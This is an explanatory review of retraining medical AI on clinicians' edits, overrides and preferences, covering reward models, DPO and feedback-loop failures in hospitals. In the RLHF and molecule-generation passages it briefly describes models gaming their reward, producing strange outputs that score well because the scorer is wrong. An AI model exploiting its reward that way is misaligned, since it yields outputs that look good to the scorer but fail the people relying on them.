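In a timing test on 20 X-rays, two radiologists took 8 to 10 minutes to outline the lungs by hand in standard cases and 10 to 15 minutes in difficult ones. Correcting a HybridMS outline took them about 2 to 2.5 minutes. Starting with a draft saved a lot of time, but the radiologists did not also correct drafts from the original model, so the timings cannot show whether retraining helped.

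### Testing the new version: 40 corrected scans in Oslo

A new version needs to be tested on cases that were used neither to train it nor to choose it over other versions. If engineers train ten versions and release the one that scores best on the test set, that score will be too high, because they chose the version partly for its luck on those cases. Liu and colleagues held out 220 scans from training but used them to select models, so the scans were not a fully independent test.

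They also tested each version of VIOLA-AI on scans from the three months in 2024 when the system ran at two hospital sites in Oslo. During that time, 2,167 patients had an urgent head scan and radiologists confirmed 154 bleeds. The test consisted of 154 scans with a bleed and 150 without. In numbers of scans, the results were:

| Version | Training scans with a bleed | Bleeds found (of 154) | Scans correctly cleared (of 150) |
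|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, from a public dataset | 122 | 121 |
| 2 | 458, after adding public and local scans | 128 | 133 |
| 3 | 498, after adding 40 that radiologists had corrected | 139 | 134 |

Sensitivity rose from 79.2% to 90.3% between versions 1 and 3, and specificity from 80.7% to 89.3%. Liu and colleagues added radiologists' corrections only in version 3. Almost all of the gain in specificity, and about a third of the gain in sensitivity, came earlier, when they added 358 ordinary training scans. They nevertheless attribute the improvement to the radiologists' feedback.

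Feedback may well have helped version 3 find the 11 extra bleeds, since the 40 scans included bleeds that earlier versions had missed. There are two other explanations. One is that the model simply benefited from more scans of local patients on local scanners, or from a better mix of bleeds. An earlier study of the model, *Radiological features of brain hemorrhage through automated segmentation from computed tomography*, had advised retraining it on more of the types of bleed that were scarce in the public dataset.

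The other, more worrying explanation is that the test included scans used to retrain version 3. The 40 corrected scans came from the same platform during the evaluation, and the test has as many bleeds as radiologists confirmed over the whole three months. Liu and colleagues do not state whether they kept the 40 scans out of the test. If they did not, there were more than enough of them to account for the 11 extra bleeds, and version 3 may have found some of those bleeds because it had been trained on the same scans.

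Liu and colleagues report that specificity on the hold-out set fell from 94% for version 2 to 90% for version 3, but this drop is probably a mistake in the table rather than a trade-off for higher sensitivity. Both tests used the same 150 scans without a bleed, so each version should have the same specificity in both. The accuracy figures for the hold-out set confirm this. Version 2 was right on 91.8% of the 220 scans, or 202, and found 69 of the 70 bleeds. It must therefore have cleared 133 of the 150 scans without a bleed, which is 88.7%.

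Version 3 found all 70 bleeds in the hold-out set, so there is no sign of forgetting, though 70 bleeds are too few to reveal whether it got worse at detecting a rare type. The researchers picked the 150 scans without a bleed because earlier versions had raised false alarms on them, which makes those versions look worse than they would on ordinary patients.

A fairer test of feedback would take little work. The team could retrain version 2 twice, once with 40 corrected errors and once with 40 local scans chosen at random and outlined from scratch, and then compare the two models on patients who came to the hospital later.

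Releasing a new version was the simplest step in Oslo because the results carried a notice that the system was not approved for clinical use. The team could replace a version as soon as the next one did better on the hold-out set. Changing the model in a product that doctors rely on may need the regulator's permission. Longo and colleagues discourage letting a system retrain itself without human supervision, because its behaviour could change in untested ways.

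### A better model without feedback

The Beijing hospital's results show how much replacing the model itself can improve a system. The hospital introduced automatic outlining for rectal cancer in May 2018 and updated the system in December 2024. Wang and colleagues compared 50 patients from before the introduction, 50 from the years with the old system and 50 from after the update. For each patient, they measured the Dice score between the AI's unedited outline and the one the doctors finally used for treatment. For the first group, they ran the old system on stored scans.

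| Patients | Area to treat | Organs to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2018, doctors drew by hand | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Old system, doctors edited its outlines | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| New system, doctors edited its outlines | 0.93 | 0.95 |

For the organs, the Dice score between the AI's outlines and the doctors' final versions rose from 0.80 to 0.88 without any change in the model. The old system produced the AI's outlines for both groups, and the patients were similar. But the doctors now started from those outlines, so their final versions ended up closer to the AI's. They may have learned from the system or left small errors alone. Either way, a rising score between the AI and the doctors who edit its work does not prove that the AI has improved. Using such edits as labels is also risky, because they partly repeat what the model drew.

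The new system does seem better by more independent measures. Two senior oncologists rated unedited outlines for 21 patients without knowing which system had made them, and gave the new system an average of 4.02 out of 5 and the old one 3.26. Six other oncologists took an average of 41 minutes to outline each patient by hand, 22 with the old system and 17 with the new one. Accuracy improved less clearly. For the area to treat, the oncologists' finished outlines scored 0.93 against the reference with the old system and 0.94 with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance.

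The hospital replaced the old model's architecture, DeepLab V3, with the newer nnU-Net V2, which is a likelier cause of these gains than clinicians' feedback. It trained both models on data from its own patients, but Wang and colleagues do not report using the oncologists' corrections from the intervening six years to train the new one. The training data may have included those corrections, since every corrected outline was in the hospital's files, but the study can't separate their effect from that of the new architecture.

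### How often hospitals close the loop

Few published systems are retrained on clinicians' corrections. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026), by researchers at Deakin University and an Australian hospital network, reports a search for studies in which experts changed an AI system's behaviour or output after deployment. The researchers read 1,630 papers in full, and 15 met their criteria. Only five of those used the experts' feedback to retrain the model. In the other ten, clinicians could check or override the output, but the model did not change.

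Even the count of five includes borderline cases. One, CLARUS, is a prototype that its developers tested on artificial data and a kidney cancer dataset. In another, which predicts the outcome of COVID-19, clinicians checked the model while its developers were still building it. The review shows that there is very little public evidence on whether retraining models on clinicians' corrections works. It doesn't show how many products in use do this, because companies can retrain their models on customers' corrections without publishing a paper.

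The review favors leaving most deployed models unchanged and having clinicians adjust the inputs, outputs or decision thresholds case by case. This avoids forgetting and the need to test each new version. But clinicians have to keep making the same adjustment, much like the radiologists in Thailand who repeatedly see the same nipple shadow flagged.

The shortage is partly due to how research is organised. Longo and colleagues point out that research teams often dissolve when a study ends, leaving a model that nobody owns. Doctors can go on correcting it for years, but no engineer is there to collect the corrections.

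## How do edits, overrides and rankings train a model?

When a radiologist redraws an outline, the new outline gives the model the correct label for every pixel. Most feedback from clinicians and scientists is less complete. When a doctor rejects a recommended drug and prescribes another, her choice shows that she thought the second drug was better for this patient, but not how much better, or whether a third would have been better than both. A chemist can often pick the more promising of two molecules without being able to rate either. Engineers can still train a model on such choices by treating each one as a comparison between two options.

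### Turning choices into scores

The usual method starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every option a score r for how good people think it is. The probability that someone prefers option A to option B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose an LLM drafts two replies to a patient, and draft A scores 1.2 and draft B scores 0.2. The gap is 1, so the probability that a doctor prefers A is 0.73. With equal scores, it would be 0.5. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would also give 0.73, because only the gap matters. A high score therefore shows only that doctors would probably prefer the draft to ones with lower scores, not that the draft is good.

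The scores come from a reward model, a neural network that takes a case and a possible output and returns a number. Its first scores are arbitrary. Engineers then give it preference pairs and calculate a loss for each one. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's choice. In the example, it is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the doctor chose A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if she chose B. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of outputs that experts prefer and lowers the scores of those they reject. The choices that the model gave the lowest probability have the largest effect.

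A fitted reward model can score outputs that no expert has seen. The simplest way to use it is to have the LLM write several drafts and show the doctor the one with the highest score. Engineers can also use the scores for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the LLM's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original LLM, because the reward model is only reliable for outputs similar to those the experts compared. Without the penalty, the LLM may learn to produce strange text that scores well.

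Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, also describe a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. DPO calculates the score from the LLM's own probabilities:

score = b × ln(probability under the new LLM / probability under the original LLM)

Engineers choose the number b to control how far the LLM can move from the original. Before training, the new and original LLMs are identical, so every score is 0 and the Bradley-Terry formula gives each draft a 0.5 probability of being preferred. Suppose training then doubles the LLM's probability of writing the preferred draft and halves its probability of writing the rejected one. If b is 0.5, the gap between the scores is 0.5 × ln 4, or 0.69, and the formula gives the preferred draft a 0.67 probability of being preferred. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it can only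 learn from the pairs it has, whereas a reward model can score new drafts as the LLM writes them.

### Edits to hospital summaries

A clinician's edit to an AI draft creates a preference pair without extra labeling, with the edited text as the preferred version and the draft as the rejected one. Engineers can also ignore the draft and use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the LLM to produce the edited text as if it were the correct answer. Both methods assume that the LLM could have written the edited text from the information it had.

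*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption often fails. A doctor may rightly add a laboratory result that the LLM never received, or something the patient told her. But an LLM trained on her version learns that summaries contain such details, and may make them up when it doesn't have them. The researchers call these edits ungrounded, because nothing in the LLM's input supports them.

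The study estimated how common ungrounded edits are from 30,000 real encounters in the United States, in which clinicians had edited notes drafted by a commercial AI product. An LLM flagged 57% of the notes as containing an ungrounded edit. One of the study's researchers reviewed 20 notes by hand and judged 80% of the flags correct, which lowers the estimate to about 46%. With so few notes checked, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to just over half. Training on raw edits would be risky even if the share were only a third.

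To sort useful edits from risky ones, the researchers split each revision into atomic edits, the smallest changes that each serve a single purpose, and give each one up to three labels. An edit is clinical if it changes the medical content, for example by correcting an error, adding something the LLM left out or replacing "antibiotics" with "vancomycin", and non-clinical if it changes only the format or style. Clinical edits are also labeled grounded or ungrounded. An edit is global if most clinicians would make it and personal if it reflects one clinician's habits, such as a preference for bullet points.

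No public dataset of real edits exists, so Jeong and colleagues simulated them. They took 5,821 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients' records, and had three small LLMs summarise each stay from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5, a much more capable LLM, then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. Nurse practitioners examined 25 of these edits and found them all reasonable.

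GPT-5.5 also labelled the edits. The researchers reversed the ones they wanted to exclude and used supervised fine-tuning to train each small LLM on the resulting summaries. For one of the three, Qwen-2.5-7B, the results were:

| Training | Overlap with the clinician's medical terms (0 to 1) | Claims supported by the notes (0 to 1) | Accuracy rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.90 | 3.4 |
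| All edits | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| Ungrounded edits removed | 0.37 | 0.88 | 3.3 |

Training on all the edits made the summaries much more like the clinician's but much less faithful to the patient's notes. Removing the edits that the notes didn't support kept nearly all of the gain in resemblance and avoided most of the loss in faithfulness. Results for the other two LLMs were broadly similar. A hospital that checked only how closely the summaries resembled its doctors' would have chosen the model trained on all the edits, despite its unsupported claims.

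The benefit depends on how thorough the filter is. Qwen recovered about half of its lost accuracy rating when the researchers removed 75% of the edits that GPT-5.5 had labelled ungrounded, and nearly all of it when they removed every one. As the researchers conclude, an imperfect filter is still worthwhile, but a hospital with a weaker labeller should expect much less benefit.

GPT-5.5 was poor at separating common edits from personal style. Given a single edit, it had to guess whether most clinicians would have made the same one. Its answer matched the nurse practitioners' majority verdict in 13 of 25 cases, about as often as a coin toss would. The nurse practitioners were unanimous on only 16 of the 25. Instead of asking an LLM to guess, a hospital with real edits could try counting how many of its doctors, say 40 out of 50, keep making the same change to similar drafts.

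Nurse practitioners also compared summaries from before and after training for ten admissions. When the LLMs had been trained on all edits, they judged the original summaries better supported by the notes in eight of the ten cases. When the researchers removed ungrounded edits from the training data, the new summaries were better supported in three cases, equal in six and worse in one. When they removed personal edits as well, the new summaries were better in five cases but worse in four. Ten admissions are too few to choose between the two filters. The comparisons took 30 hours of experts' time, which explains why the test was so small.

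The simulation probably exaggerates both the gains and the harm. GPT-5.5 added every clinical detail that appeared only in the clinician's summary, so Qwen's drafts grew from an average of 107 words to 305. A busy doctor is unlikely to triple the length of every draft. MIMIC-III also lacks some of the information that clinicians had at the time, so some edits look ungrounded only because a note is missing. Because a more capable LLM wrote the edits, the smaller models may have improved partly by imitating it. Most of the researchers worked or interned at Abridge AI, which makes software that drafts clinical notes, so the company could next train a model on real edits and measure whether doctors then have less to correct.

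### Overridden recommendations

Ungrounded edits are still useful to engineers because they show what information the LLM lacks. If doctors keep adding the same laboratory result, the hospital should send that result to the LLM. Singh and colleagues apply similar reasoning to overrides.

Singh and colleagues start from a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. They treat each override as a preference pair made by an expert, with the clinician's action as the preferred option, whereas hospitals usually see overrides as a failure of the alerts. They also point out that a modification is more informative than a plain rejection, because a doctor who halves the recommended dose shows that the drug was right but the dose was too high.

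But many of the reasons clinicians override advice have nothing to do with whether the advice was good. The proposal divides overrides into five kinds. Most of its examples concern SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that reduce hospital admissions for heart failure.

| Kind of override | Example | What engineers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient says she has stopped taking a medicine, but her chart doesn't show it | Give the model the missing information |
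| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because of the patient's potassium level | Update the reward model |
| Workflow | There is no time to explain the drug until next week | Leave the override out of training |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Tell the model about the rule |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug and refers her to a cardiologist | Update the estimate of his capability and offer him support |

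Clinicians rarely record which kind of override they are making, so another model would have to infer it. Its inputs would be what the clinician did instead, the clinician's past overrides, what colleagues do with similar patients, and any reason the clinician selected from a menu. It would output a probability for each kind, because one override can have several causes.

The proposal then extends the Bradley-Terry formula so that the reward for an action depends on both the patient's condition and the organisation's contract, which covers how it is paid. A clinic paid per visit gains from a referral, while one paid a bonus for good disease control gains from prompt treatment. Including the contract helps explain clinicians' choices, but the best treatment for a patient does not change with the clinic's income, and a model that learns which treatments suit the payment system may recommend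 them. Singh and colleagues accept that systems trained where clinics are paid per visit will learn the wrong lessons, and they propose changing how clinics are paid.

The third condition is the clinician's capability in the relevant area of medicine, from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies the gap in rewards by

β = β₀ + β₁ × capability

Suppose β₀ is 0.2, β₁ is 2, and one action is one point better than another. A clinician with a capability of 0.9 has a β of 2, so she would choose the better action 88% of the time. A clinician with a capability of 0.2 has a β of 0.6 and would choose it 65% of the time. Training also gives more weight to the more capable clinician's choices. Without this weighting, the model might stop giving advice that is correct but difficult to follow.

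The formula can never give a clinician more than a 50% chance of rejecting the better action, because β stays positive however low their capability. This is a flaw, since in Singh and colleagues' own illustration 80% of early-career nurse practitioners override a recommendation that is mostly correct. The formula treats inexperienced clinicians as choosing more randomly, but in the example they consistently choose the referral. The extra weight for capable clinicians may compensate for this, depending on β₀, β₁ and how many inexperienced clinicians there are.

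Nobody knows the rewards or the clinicians' capabilities in advance, so the proposal is to estimate them in turn. Engineers first hold the reward model fixed and score each clinician's capability by how well the model predicts that clinician's choices. They then hold those scores fixed and retrain the reward model, giving more weight to clinicians with high scores. They repeat both steps until the estimates stabilize. Before there are any overrides to learn from, they base the scores on credentials, specialty and years of experience.

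This procedure is circular, because clinicians score highly by agreeing with the reward model, which then learns mostly from those who score highly. A doctor who is right where the model is wrong would look less capable. Singh and colleagues recognise this and propose checking the finished model against patients' outcomes, and rejecting it if the actions it scores highest are associated with worse results. That check could mislead, since doctors may override advice most often for their sickest patients, who do worse whatever the treatment. Singh and colleagues call for statistical methods to correct for such differences but do not develop them.

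*Learning from Disagreement* reports no data, and its override rates and comparisons of clinicians are illustrations. The framework grew out of work on a system already in use at Altitude, where the authors work, and they say they will report tests of it separately. They estimate that a clinician with 200 patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week. In a 40-hour week, that is one every four to six minutes. At that rate, many responses would probably be quick clicks, and an acceptance from someone who accepts nearly everything contains little information. The five kinds of override are the most useful part of the proposal, and a hospital could use them without the rest by asking clinicians to give a reason with one click.

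### Dismissed drug-interaction alerts

*Closing the loop* (Spanakis, De Pauw and colleagues, 2026) makes a related proposal for software that warns of dangerous drug combinations. Such software usually applies fixed rules to pairs of drugs. It may rate the statin atorvastatin and the antibiotic clarithromycin as a moderate risk for everyone, although muscle damage is a greater danger for a patient over 65 with liver disease. Doctors and pharmacists allow for such differences when they confirm, dismiss or comment on an alert. Spanakis and colleagues would adjust the software's estimate of risk using these responses, laboratory knowledge of how the drugs interact, and records of patients who came to harm.

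This too is a proposal without a trial of the system. It introduces no new algorithm and leaves open how often the model should be updated. When clinicians disagree, it would give more weight to those with a better reputation. The difficulty, as with Singh and colleagues' capability scores, is that someone has to decide whose judgement is better.

Dismissals are a particularly poor guide to risk when harm is rare. If a drug combination seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a pharmacist who dismisses the alert for 200 patients has an 82% chance of seeing no harm at all. She may reasonably conclude that the alert is a nuisance, and a model trained on her dismissals will classify it as one. She may also dismiss an alert because she has noticed the danger and arranged a blood test, in which case the model should keep the warning and perhaps suggest the test. The proposal therefore needs records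 of harm, because a model trained on clicks alone would tend to suppress warnings.

### Chemists' choices between molecules

Drug companies have a different reason for training models on preferences. Their chemists repeatedly decide which molecules to make next, partly from experience that they find hard to put into rules. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, tried to capture that experience in a model called MolSkill. The study is early by the field's standards, but it involved real experts and its data are published.

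Over several months, 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis made more than 5,000 choices, each between two molecules. The researchers used active learning to select the pairs. They trained a neural network to score each molecule, using the same calculation as a reward model except that lower scores were better. The AUC of its predictions, which would be 0.5 for random guessing, rose from 0.6 with 1,000 comparisons to just over 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising when the data ran out.

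The chemists' own disagreements limit how high it can go. In two preliminary rounds, the kappa between chemists was 0.40 and 0.32. The kappa between a chemist's first and second choices on repeated pairs averaged about 0.6. If both options are chosen equally often, two chemists agree on 66% to 70% of pairs, and a chemist repeats an earlier choice on about 80%.

Some of the disagreement reflects consistent differences in taste. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (2012) modelled individual chemists' selections and found that one cared most about a fragment's size and another about its polarity. MolSkill gives each molecule a single score for everyone. If half of the chemists want large molecules and the other half want polar ones, that score averages their preferences and may not match any one chemist's.

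How the question is asked also matters. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, which uses 1,000 of the MolSkill comparisons to test LLMs, says the question encouraged chemists to answer quickly and rely on their feelings. This makes it possible to collect thousands of answers but leaves out much of a chemist's expertise. According to *The Chemical Imitation Game*, an experienced chemist also considers whether the company can make the molecule cheaply, how the body will break it down, whether its mechanism suits the disease and whether it is new enough to patent. Two structures on a screen don't give enough information for most of these judgements. An LLM that did well on the 1,000 comparisons would show that it shares chemists' first impressions.

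### Are the preferred molecules better drugs?

Choung and colleagues did not show that they are. Their closest test was whether MolSkill could tell approved drugs from molecules that a computer had generated by combining atoms in many ways. It did this much better than QED, a standard formula for how closely a molecule resembles existing drugs. However, the approved drugs were much larger than the generated molecules, and QED tends to give large molecules worse scores. When the researchers compared smaller molecules of similar size, QED could separate the groups too, but MolSkill did better among the larger ones.

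They also used MolSkill to steer a generative model, which proposes new molecules. One setting produced molecules that MolSkill predicted chemists would like, and the other produced molecules it predicted they would dislike. Judged by eye, without laboratory tests, the first group looked reasonable, while the second had long floppy chains and reactive parts that chemists avoid. The researchers also found it useful to limit or stop the search as scores approached their extremes. A generative model that searches for the best possible score will eventually find molecules that score well because the scoring model is wrong about them, which is why RLHF needs its penalty.

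Other early work relied partly on simulated experts. *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* (2022) was presented as the first proof of principle for guiding a generative model with a chemist's feedback, and it tested the system with both a simulated chemist and a real one. One of its two methods adjusts goals the chemist has already chosen, such as the desired range for a property, and the other learns a score from the chemist's responses alone. *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* (Nahal, Menke and colleagues, 2024) combined expert feedback with active learning, which selects the most informative molecules for people to review. Simulation remains common. *Virtual Laboratories* (2025) describes a system in which a real or "synthetic" chemist can label molecules as good or bad, and its example uses the synthetic one. Tests with a simulated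 chemist can show that an algorithm recovers a known preference, but not that real chemists' preferences lead to better drugs.

*From Generalist to Specialist* (2024), a survey of LLMs for chemistry, found that most learn from AI or software feedback because human feedback requires deep knowledge and there are few good tools for collecting it. For example, docking software can estimate how well a molecule fits a protein and return a score without a chemist. Preference methods can use such scores too. DPO, which *De Novo Molecular Design Enabled by Direct Preference Optimization and Curriculum Learning* (2025) applies to molecule design, needs only pairs of molecules with one marked as preferred, and the calculation is the same whether a chemist or a program made the choice.

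*Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025) presents CheapVS, a successor to MolSkill that uses a few chemists' pairwise choices to decide which molecules in a large library to examine. The choices help it balance several properties, so the chemists don't have to state exactly how much of one they would give up for another. While screening only a small part of the library, CheapVS found up to 16 of 37 known drugs for a protein called EGFR and up to 36 of 57 for another, DRD2. This is a somewhat better test than MolSkill's, because finding real drugs is stronger evidence than matching chemists' preferences. But these drugs were already known, and chemists developed their tastes partly by studying successful drugs, so the result may not carry over to new kinds of molecule.

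More recent systems try to get more from each expert than a choice between two options. *FRAGMENTA* (2025) argues that chemists' feedback is too often just a yes or no. Its software asks them to clarify vague comments about a group of molecules, then turns the answers into new goals for the generative model. *GEMS* (2026), which designs sustainable chemicals, lets chemists directly control a genetic algorithm, a program that improves molecules by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. *MolecularCanvas* (2026) lets them specify parts of the structure. These approaches make sense because a chemist who rejects a molecule for one reactive group can say so, whereas a reward model might need hundreds of comparisons to work it out. The drawback is that a chemist has to take part in each project, while MolSkill, once trained, can score millions of molecules without one.

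Whichever method a company uses, chemists' approval is weak evidence that a drug will work. Ramadurai and Banerjee (2026), in *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, note that almost 90% of the candidates that enter clinical trials fail to win approval. Chemists had selected most of those candidates from many alternatives, and much of what went wrong was biology that nobody could have seen in the structure. Ramadurai and Banerjee favour systems in which automated laboratories test the molecules and the model learns from the results. An experiment measures what a molecule does, but it costs far more than asking a chemist to rank it, so chemists' rankings may be most useful for choosing which molecules to test. A company could check this by using MolSkill and QED to pick 50 molecules each, making all 100 and running the same experiments on them.

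## What goes wrong when a model learns from the people it advises?

The Novartis chemists were choosing between two molecules, not judging a model's advice. Clinicians, by contrast, usually give feedback after seeing the model's advice, which may by then have changed their opinion, the patient's treatment or the decision to order a test. The hospital's records therefore partly reflect the model's earlier output, and retraining on them can preserve the model's errors or add new ones.

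### Approved errors

Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 of them wrong. Radiologists correct 60 of the errors, approve the other 40 and leave all the correct readings alone. The hospital stores the final readings as labels. The AI agrees with 940 of the 1,000 labels, so it appears 94% accurate when its real accuracy is 90%.

The AI appears more accurate when the radiologists check its work less carefully. If they had caught only 20 errors, the AI would have agreed with 980 of the 1,000 labels and seemed 98% accurate. Radiologists in any hospital are likely to miss some errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong.

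A hospital that uses these labels to choose between new versions could also release the worse one. A version that learned all 60 corrections but repeated the 40 approved errors would match every label and score 100%, while a version that read every scan correctly would score 96%.

A wrong prediction can also come true because people act on it. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that wrongly predicts an intensive-care patient will die. If doctors trust it and switch him from treatment to palliative care, he may die, and the prediction will then look correct in his record. The researchers simulated this with about 31,000 stays at a Boston hospital, where about 10% of the patients had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, they changed the patient's outcome to death, then retrained the model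 on the changed records.

A model retrained every year did better than one never updated when the records were accurate, but worse with the changed records. In another experiment, the false-positive rate, here the share of survivors whom the model predicted would die, started at 0.2 and kept rising over about 50 updates, while the AUC stayed almost the same. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and that ranking hardly changed, but more and more survivors scored above the cut-off for predicting death.

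This was a worst case, and the false-positive rate rose more slowly when the simulated clinicians sometimes used their own judgement. Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 would die anyway. At a false-positive rate of 0.2, the model would also flag 180 of the 900 who would survive. If they all died, the hospital's death rate would almost triple, and somebody would notice. The simulation therefore shows how the loop works but is a poor guide to how fast it would run in a real hospital. The loop is more plausible with labels that nobody compares with the patient's outcome, such as the 40 approved scans.

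A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), tested ways to slow the build-up of errors. The cut-off with the best F1 score, a common measure that balances missed deaths against false alarms, had a false-positive rate of 0.19. A stricter cut-off, with a rate of 0.09, had a slightly lower F1 score at first but led to a better model after about three years of updates. Large neural networks got worse faster than simple models because they could fit the wrong labels more closely.

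The researchers also tried to find the wrong labels automatically. This is harder than finding random typing errors, because a label that came from the model's mistake fits the pattern the model has already learned. On one dataset, about credit risk, none of their methods beat chance. The most effective fix was to leave out of retraining every new case that the model had predicted as positive, including those it got right.

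### Labels the AI has not influenced

A more direct remedy for approved errors is a blinded second reading, in which another radiologist reads a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's output or the first radiologist's verdict. In the example, a sample of 100 of the 940 scans on which the AI and the label agree would contain about four approved errors, though it could contain one or eight by chance. The hospital could learn from this that 94% is too high, but most of the wrong labels would be outside the sample and remain uncorrected.

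Asking the first radiologist to reconsider is less reliable than getting a second reading because she has already seen the AI's answer. Adam and colleagues recommend recording a clinician's opinion just before and just after she sees the prediction, which also measures how much the prediction changed her mind. They accept that this is practical only for a random fraction of patients because it interrupts the work. Second readings also take experts' time, and two radiologists can miss the same faint fracture.

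Labels from follow-up results, such as a biopsy, an operation or a scan six months later, can correct cases that both the AI and the radiologists got wrong. But the hospital has to wait for these labels, and many patients never have a test that would show whether the diagnosis was right.

The hospital also needs a fixed test set that experts labeled without the AI. The system in the example would score about 90% on it, no matter how many errors the radiologists had approved since. Keeping the same cases makes versions of the system comparable, but the set becomes dated as scanners and patients change. A hospital can add new cases each year, also labeled without the AI, and report results for the old and new cases separately.

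In their earlier paper, Adam and colleagues suggest a simpler check, testing whether the model's measured sensitivity rises after launch. If an unchanged model seems to catch a larger share of cases, its predictions may be influencing the labels. The check cannot rule out other explanations, such as easier cases.

### Successful warnings

Retraining can also make a model worse when its warnings are right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure stays stable, the record contains the warning signs but not the low blood pressure. Retraining on such records can teach the model that those signs are less dangerous than they are.

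Imagine 100 patients with the same warning signs, of whom 40 would develop low blood pressure without early treatment. The model warns about all 100, and the staff prevent half of the 40 cases, so a model retrained on these records will put the risk at 20%. If it gives a warning only above 30%, it will stop warning about such patients, the staff will stop treating them early, and 40 in 100 will again develop low blood pressure. More generally, updating a risk score that already influences treatment can make its predictions miscalibrated, as Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*.

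Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the damage with records from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and used it in the next. In 5% of the cases where it correctly predicted a death, they changed the outcome to survival, as though staff had acted on the warning and saved the patient. They then retrained the model on the changed records.

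After one retraining, the model's AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when its predictions had no effect on patients. At a cut-off meant to catch 90% of deaths, specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44, so 73 of every 100 survivors would have set off a false alarm instead of 56.

These figures are surprisingly bad for such a small change, and successful warnings may not be the only cause. Vaid and colleagues also turned 1% of the correctly predicted survivals into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model had rated them as safe. If 10% of 1,000 patients die, the warnings change the outcomes of four or five patients and neglect changes about four more. The comparison seems to have included no neglect, so the drop probably combines both effects. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, and to 0.41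 when 50% did. If successful warnings caused most of the drop, ten times as many of them would probably have lowered specificity by more than this.

Training a new model instead of retraining the old one does not necessarily avoid the problem. In another experiment, Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicts kidney injury, then used the resulting records to train a separate model that predicts death. The records contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings prevented the injury in the simulation, 185 of those patients survived instead. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, though its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. A hospital with several models therefore needs to record which warnings staff acted on, including those from models it no longer uses.

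### How large is the effect in a working hospital?

An estimate from a system in use is less alarming. Since October 2020, CHARTwatch has predicted which patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented a bad outcome, then simulated retraining under a range of assumptions. In the simulation closest to what they had observed, alerts prevented the outcome in about 10% of the flagged patients who would otherwise have had it. Contamination lowered the AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses accumulated.

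The estimate comes from a conference poster and depends on judging what would have happened without an alert, which nobody can observe. Clinicians also disagreed with 34 of the 100 alerts, which limited how much the alerts could change. Contamination should be greater at a hospital whose staff act on more warnings or whose treatments work better. Even so, the loss was much smaller than in the worst result from Vaid and colleagues, although the success rate, at 10%, was twice as high. This is another reason to doubt that successful warnings alone caused the earlier drop.

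Even small losses in performance can lead a hospital to make the wrong decision about retraining. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a model can stay accurate after launch and still harm patients, while a fall in its AUC, which measures how well it separates high-risk from low-risk patients, may be a sign of benefit. An engineer who retrains whenever the AUC falls could therefore be changing a model that is helping patients. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends investigating the cause of a change before retraining, and keeping a plan to return to the previous version.

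### Leaving out patients, or adjusting for treatment

The simplest remedy for contaminated outcomes is to leave them out. Colacci and colleagues removed every patient who had an alert but no bad outcome, since the alert might have prevented one, and concluded that this may help. But it also removes the false alarms, which show where the model was wrong. Suppose 100 alerts consist of 60 false alarms, 36 patients who deteriorate despite the alert and four who would have deteriorated without it. Removing the four misleading records also removes the 60 false alarms, leaving only the 36 patients who deteriorated.

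Vaid and colleagues tried dropping all patients for whom staff had acted on a prediction. They also tried keeping these patients and giving the model data showing that staff had acted. In the experiment with repeated retraining, these changes mostly did not restore specificity. In the kidney experiment, they helped to varying degrees when few warnings succeeded, but made no noticeable difference when many did.

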